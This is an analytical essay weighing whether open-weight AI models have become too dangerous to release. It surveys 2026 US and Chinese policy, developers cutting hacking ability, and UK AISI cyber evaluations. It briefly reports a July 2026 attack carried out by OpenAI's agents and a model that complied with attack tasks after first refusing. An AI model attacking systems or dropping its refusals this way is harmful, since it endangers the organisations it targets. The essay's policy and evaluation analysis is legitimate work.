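Sutskever gave no date beyond "a few years", which usually means about three. That period ended in March 2026, though a generous reading might allow five years. "Everyone" can't be literal, because almost any claim has some dissenters. A fairer test is whether most developers, independent researchers and governments now treat the question as settled.

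### Kimi K3 and the open letter

When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, it said it would release the model's weights, which left eleven days for critics to object. TechInformed reported that Moonshot went ahead with the release.

Some US officials did want limits, and had explored procurement restrictions, cybersecurity warnings and other pressure short of a ban, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have blocked American access to their technology without a government licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese companies if it found they had stolen American intellectual property.

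The officials objected mainly that the models were Chinese, or that Chinese developers had copied American ones. Their alarm supports Sutskever's argument less than it seems to, because his argument applies to any developer, while their objections would not apply to an equally capable open-weight model from Meta.

American companies lobbied against limits. On 22 July more than 200 startups wrote to the administration opposing an outright ban, which they said could hand the market to a few giants, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. Two days later came a letter from much larger companies, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It asks policymakers to do four things:

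- give startups and researchers more access to computing power;
- invest in shared datasets and tools for testing models;
- avoid "premature restrictions on open models";
- pursue unlawful copying of closed models without restricting distillation in general.

The letter concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. It argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Relying on a few closed models is also dangerous, according to the letter, because someone can breach them or they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

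Twenty-five companies signed the letter at first, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. OpenAI did not, though Altman wrote that he was "glad to see this", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*, apparently a copy of a CNBC report. OpenAI signed soon afterwards, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, including Google, Amazon and SpaceX.

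Anthropic is not on the list. A few days earlier, its co-founder Jack Clark had written in *Import AI 465* that the gap between "the controllable frontier and the lawless openly diffused frontier" was shrinking (Clark, 2026). That is much closer to Sutskever's view, although Clark described a danger and did not propose a ban.

The letter is poor evidence that open release is wise, because Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, Microsoft rents them servers, and startups save money by using the models. OpenAI's signature is more surprising, because it mainly sells access to closed models. Fortune (2026) reported on the day of the letter that OpenAI, like Anthropic, had warned Washington about the risks of strong Chinese open models. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI wants American open models to compete with Chinese ones. Still, OpenAI would be very unlikely to have signed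 if Sutskever's prediction had come true.

However, the letter doesn't say when a restriction would stop being "premature". Someone who accepted Sutskever's threshold could have signed in good conscience if they thought the open models of July 2026 were still below it.

### Policy by November 2026

The American government did not treat open weights as an obvious danger. On 4 August the White House showed AI companies a plan for testing the most advanced models before release. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which cites American media, the plan is voluntary and covers only closed American models with the strongest hacking abilities. Officials left out American open-weight models, at least until one makes a breakthrough.

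By Sutskever's reasoning this is backwards, because a test before release matters most when the developer can't withdraw the model afterwards. But the officials may have thought that no American open-weight model was yet good enough at hacking to need a test.

The US government has been stricter about Chinese models. On 19 October the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, and outside services that use its model, from their computer systems. The department feared that sensitive data would reach China, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026). The order doesn't stop anyone else from downloading the model's weights.

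In November the Trump administration was considering making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to a Reuters report in Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Under the proposal, Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service, would have to say so on its website. Reuters said the aim was to "name and shame" without adding new restrictions.

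A separate Commerce Department rule, which took effect on 19 November, tightens control over advanced chips and over Chinese companies' remote use of them in foreign data centers, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. This could slow the training of future Chinese models, open or closed, but it can't affect weights that people have already downloaded. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only "at the right chokepoints", which could include chips.

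China had seemed to favor openness. In July its leader, Xi Jinping, called for encouraging open source, and some observers took this as a decision to accept the risks. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, pointed out that Xi called for security and control in the same speech, and thought China had not yet decided how to balance these with openness.

On 16 October two Chinese ministries proposed export controls that would reach model weights directly. A company would need a licence to export the weights of a model that meets any one of three tests, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026):

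- its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters (roughly, the number of its weights);
- it ranks among the world's top ten on any of several measures, such as overall performance or how much people use it.

No released Chinese model was thought to have passed the first test, and the largest had used about a fifth of the computing that test requires. Four had passed the second, including Kimi K3. The third is vague enough that many more could pass it.

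But the draft restricts open release much less than this suggests. A commerce ministry spokesperson said that companies would get nearly automatic licences to open-source their AI technology, and that the controls would not cover anything already public (Xie and Huang, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). A company in Moonshot's position would have to apply for a licence but could probably still publish. ChinaTalk notes that the exemption for public technology also gives developers a reason to rush out large models before the rule takes effect.

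The draft would ban the export of technology for generating malicious code with AI because, the spokesperson said, terrorists or other hostile groups might get hold of it. But ChinaTalk thinks the controls on large models serve mainly to protect Chinese intellectual property.

China's draft rules would require a license for weights but not for API access by customers abroad, while the American testing plan covers closed models and exempts open weights. The two leading countries would probably not have proposed opposite rules if it were obvious whether to restrict open weights. The Chinese rules were still a draft in mid-November, and the United States does not appear to have restricted the publication of weights.

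### Chinese developers become more careful

After the ministries published the draft, several Chinese companies began withholding some of what they would once have released. Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba unveiled its newest flagship Qwen model without releasing its weights, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI employee, said in November that models' hacking ability, and soon their biological ability, "will reach a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm".

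Yao's remark nearly matches Sutskever's argument, and it comes from a company that gives models away. These companies won many of their users through open weights, so they have something to lose by being careful. But the draft export ban gave them a legal reason for caution, and Alibaba may just want to sell access to its best model. Tencent and Moonshot also responded to the danger by removing an ability rather than giving up on releasing capable models. They seem to agree that some abilities are too dangerous to give away, which is a narrower view than Sutskever's.

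It's unclear how well this will work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found fundamental limits to safeguarding open-weight models, and a skilled attacker may be able to train some of the missing ability back into a model. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing hacking material from the training data balanced cost and effectiveness well but was "not perfect".

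Sutskever's prediction, read as a forecast about opinion, has failed if "a few years" means three. Opinion was moving toward his view by late 2026, at least on hacking, so the prediction could still come true by March 2028.

### How close open models are to the frontier

Whether open release has become unwise depends partly on what open models can do. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared the hacking abilities of open and closed models. It found that two leading open-weight models did about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

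UK AISI used two kinds of test. In the first, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged in difficulty from those suited to a technical person with little knowledge of security to those suited to an expert with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, matched two closed models from February, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

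The second test was a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model that was seven months older and hadn't been among the best at hacking even then. V4-Pro was therefore more than seven months behind on this test, so the headline range describes GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. UK AISI gave the network results less weight because it had fewer simulations than short tasks.

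The open models were also cheaper. A full-length run of the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but it usually complied when the testers asked again.

UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, then tested Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run arbitrary code. The best models achieved it for 20 of the flaws on average.

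The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company might be harder to attack. Still, anyone can now download a model with a modest version of the ability that worried Sutskever.

People have already used open models for both attack and defence. Ding and Anderson report that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries. This shows the misuse is real, but not how much the model helped the hackers.

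Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, to help contain the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents. Its head of machine learning, Yacine Jernite, told CNBC that the company had first tried Anthropic's closed model Fable 5. That model's safeguards couldn't distinguish Hugging Face's defensive work from an attack. Anthropic could fix this by giving trusted defenders a less restricted version, but a company under attack may not have time to apply for one.

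Sutskever's example was an AI-run biology laboratory, but none of these results concern biology. UK AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests.

### What the gap implies about an open Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking on the company's own risk scale. If that rating is right, it would be very hard to justify letting anyone download Astra with its hacking ability intact. Sutskever's first claim is therefore probably correct about the most capable model of late 2026, but this doesn't show that it is correct about K3, which is much weaker.

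OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September. If open models stay four to seven months behind, one should match it between January and early April 2027. In June, Andrew Strait, an official at UK AISI, similarly warned that open models might be only five to seven months behind the best closed models of that time (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*).

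The gap between open and closed models isn't a reliable way to predict a date, though. UK AISI found that open models matched closed models released in or before February 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest increases in hacking ability the institute had seen, and it said its results did not predict whether open models would repeat them. The gap also depends on what developers choose to release, and Tencent and Moonshot have started deliberately removing hacking ability from their models. Even an open model that equalled Astra on UK AISI's tests might not be "Critical", because OpenAI judged Astra by its own standard.

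On the other hand, UK AISI thought it had probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it hadn't tried to get the best possible performance out of them. Anyone with the weights can keep trying to improve that performance.

The institute, like Brockman with his "Defender's Window", wanted defenders to use the four-month gap to prepare, but that is very little time for a hospital that needs to replace old equipment.

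### If the threshold came late

Sutskever could reply that he was right about the threshold and wrong only about when models would reach it. He admitted at Stanford that people could debate where the threshold is. Astra's rating gives this reply some support, because a closed model reached a dangerous level about three and a half years after the interview. Open models may follow in 2027, which would fit the generous reading of "a few years".

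Sutskever can reasonably use this defence once. But if he could repeat it every time the date passed, no evidence could count against him, so the defence needs a deadline and a result that would prove him wrong.

Suppose that by March 2027 somebody publishes the weights of a model that matches Astra on UK AISI's tests, and people then use it freely for a year. If investigators found no serious attack in that time that would have been much harder without the model, Sutskever's first claim would look wrong for hacking at that level. If governments and independent researchers were also still divided in March 2028, his second claim would have failed even on the five-year reading.

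An attack that shut down several hospitals would support Sutskever's prediction if investigators traced it to a downloaded model with its safeguards removed. The investigators would also need to show that the marginal risk from releasing the model openly was large, and to weigh the harm against attacks that defenders such as Hugging Face had stopped with open models.

A year without major attacks would be harder to interpret if defenders had used the months before release to repair their systems. Such a year would suggest that open release can be safe after a delay, which supports staged release rather than keeping powerful models closed forever.

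It's also possible that nobody will publish such a model. This would be good evidence for both of Sutskever's claims if companies that profit from open weights held back without any law requiring it and said they feared misuse. It wouldn't support either claim if they held back because the Chinese government wanted to keep valuable technology in China.
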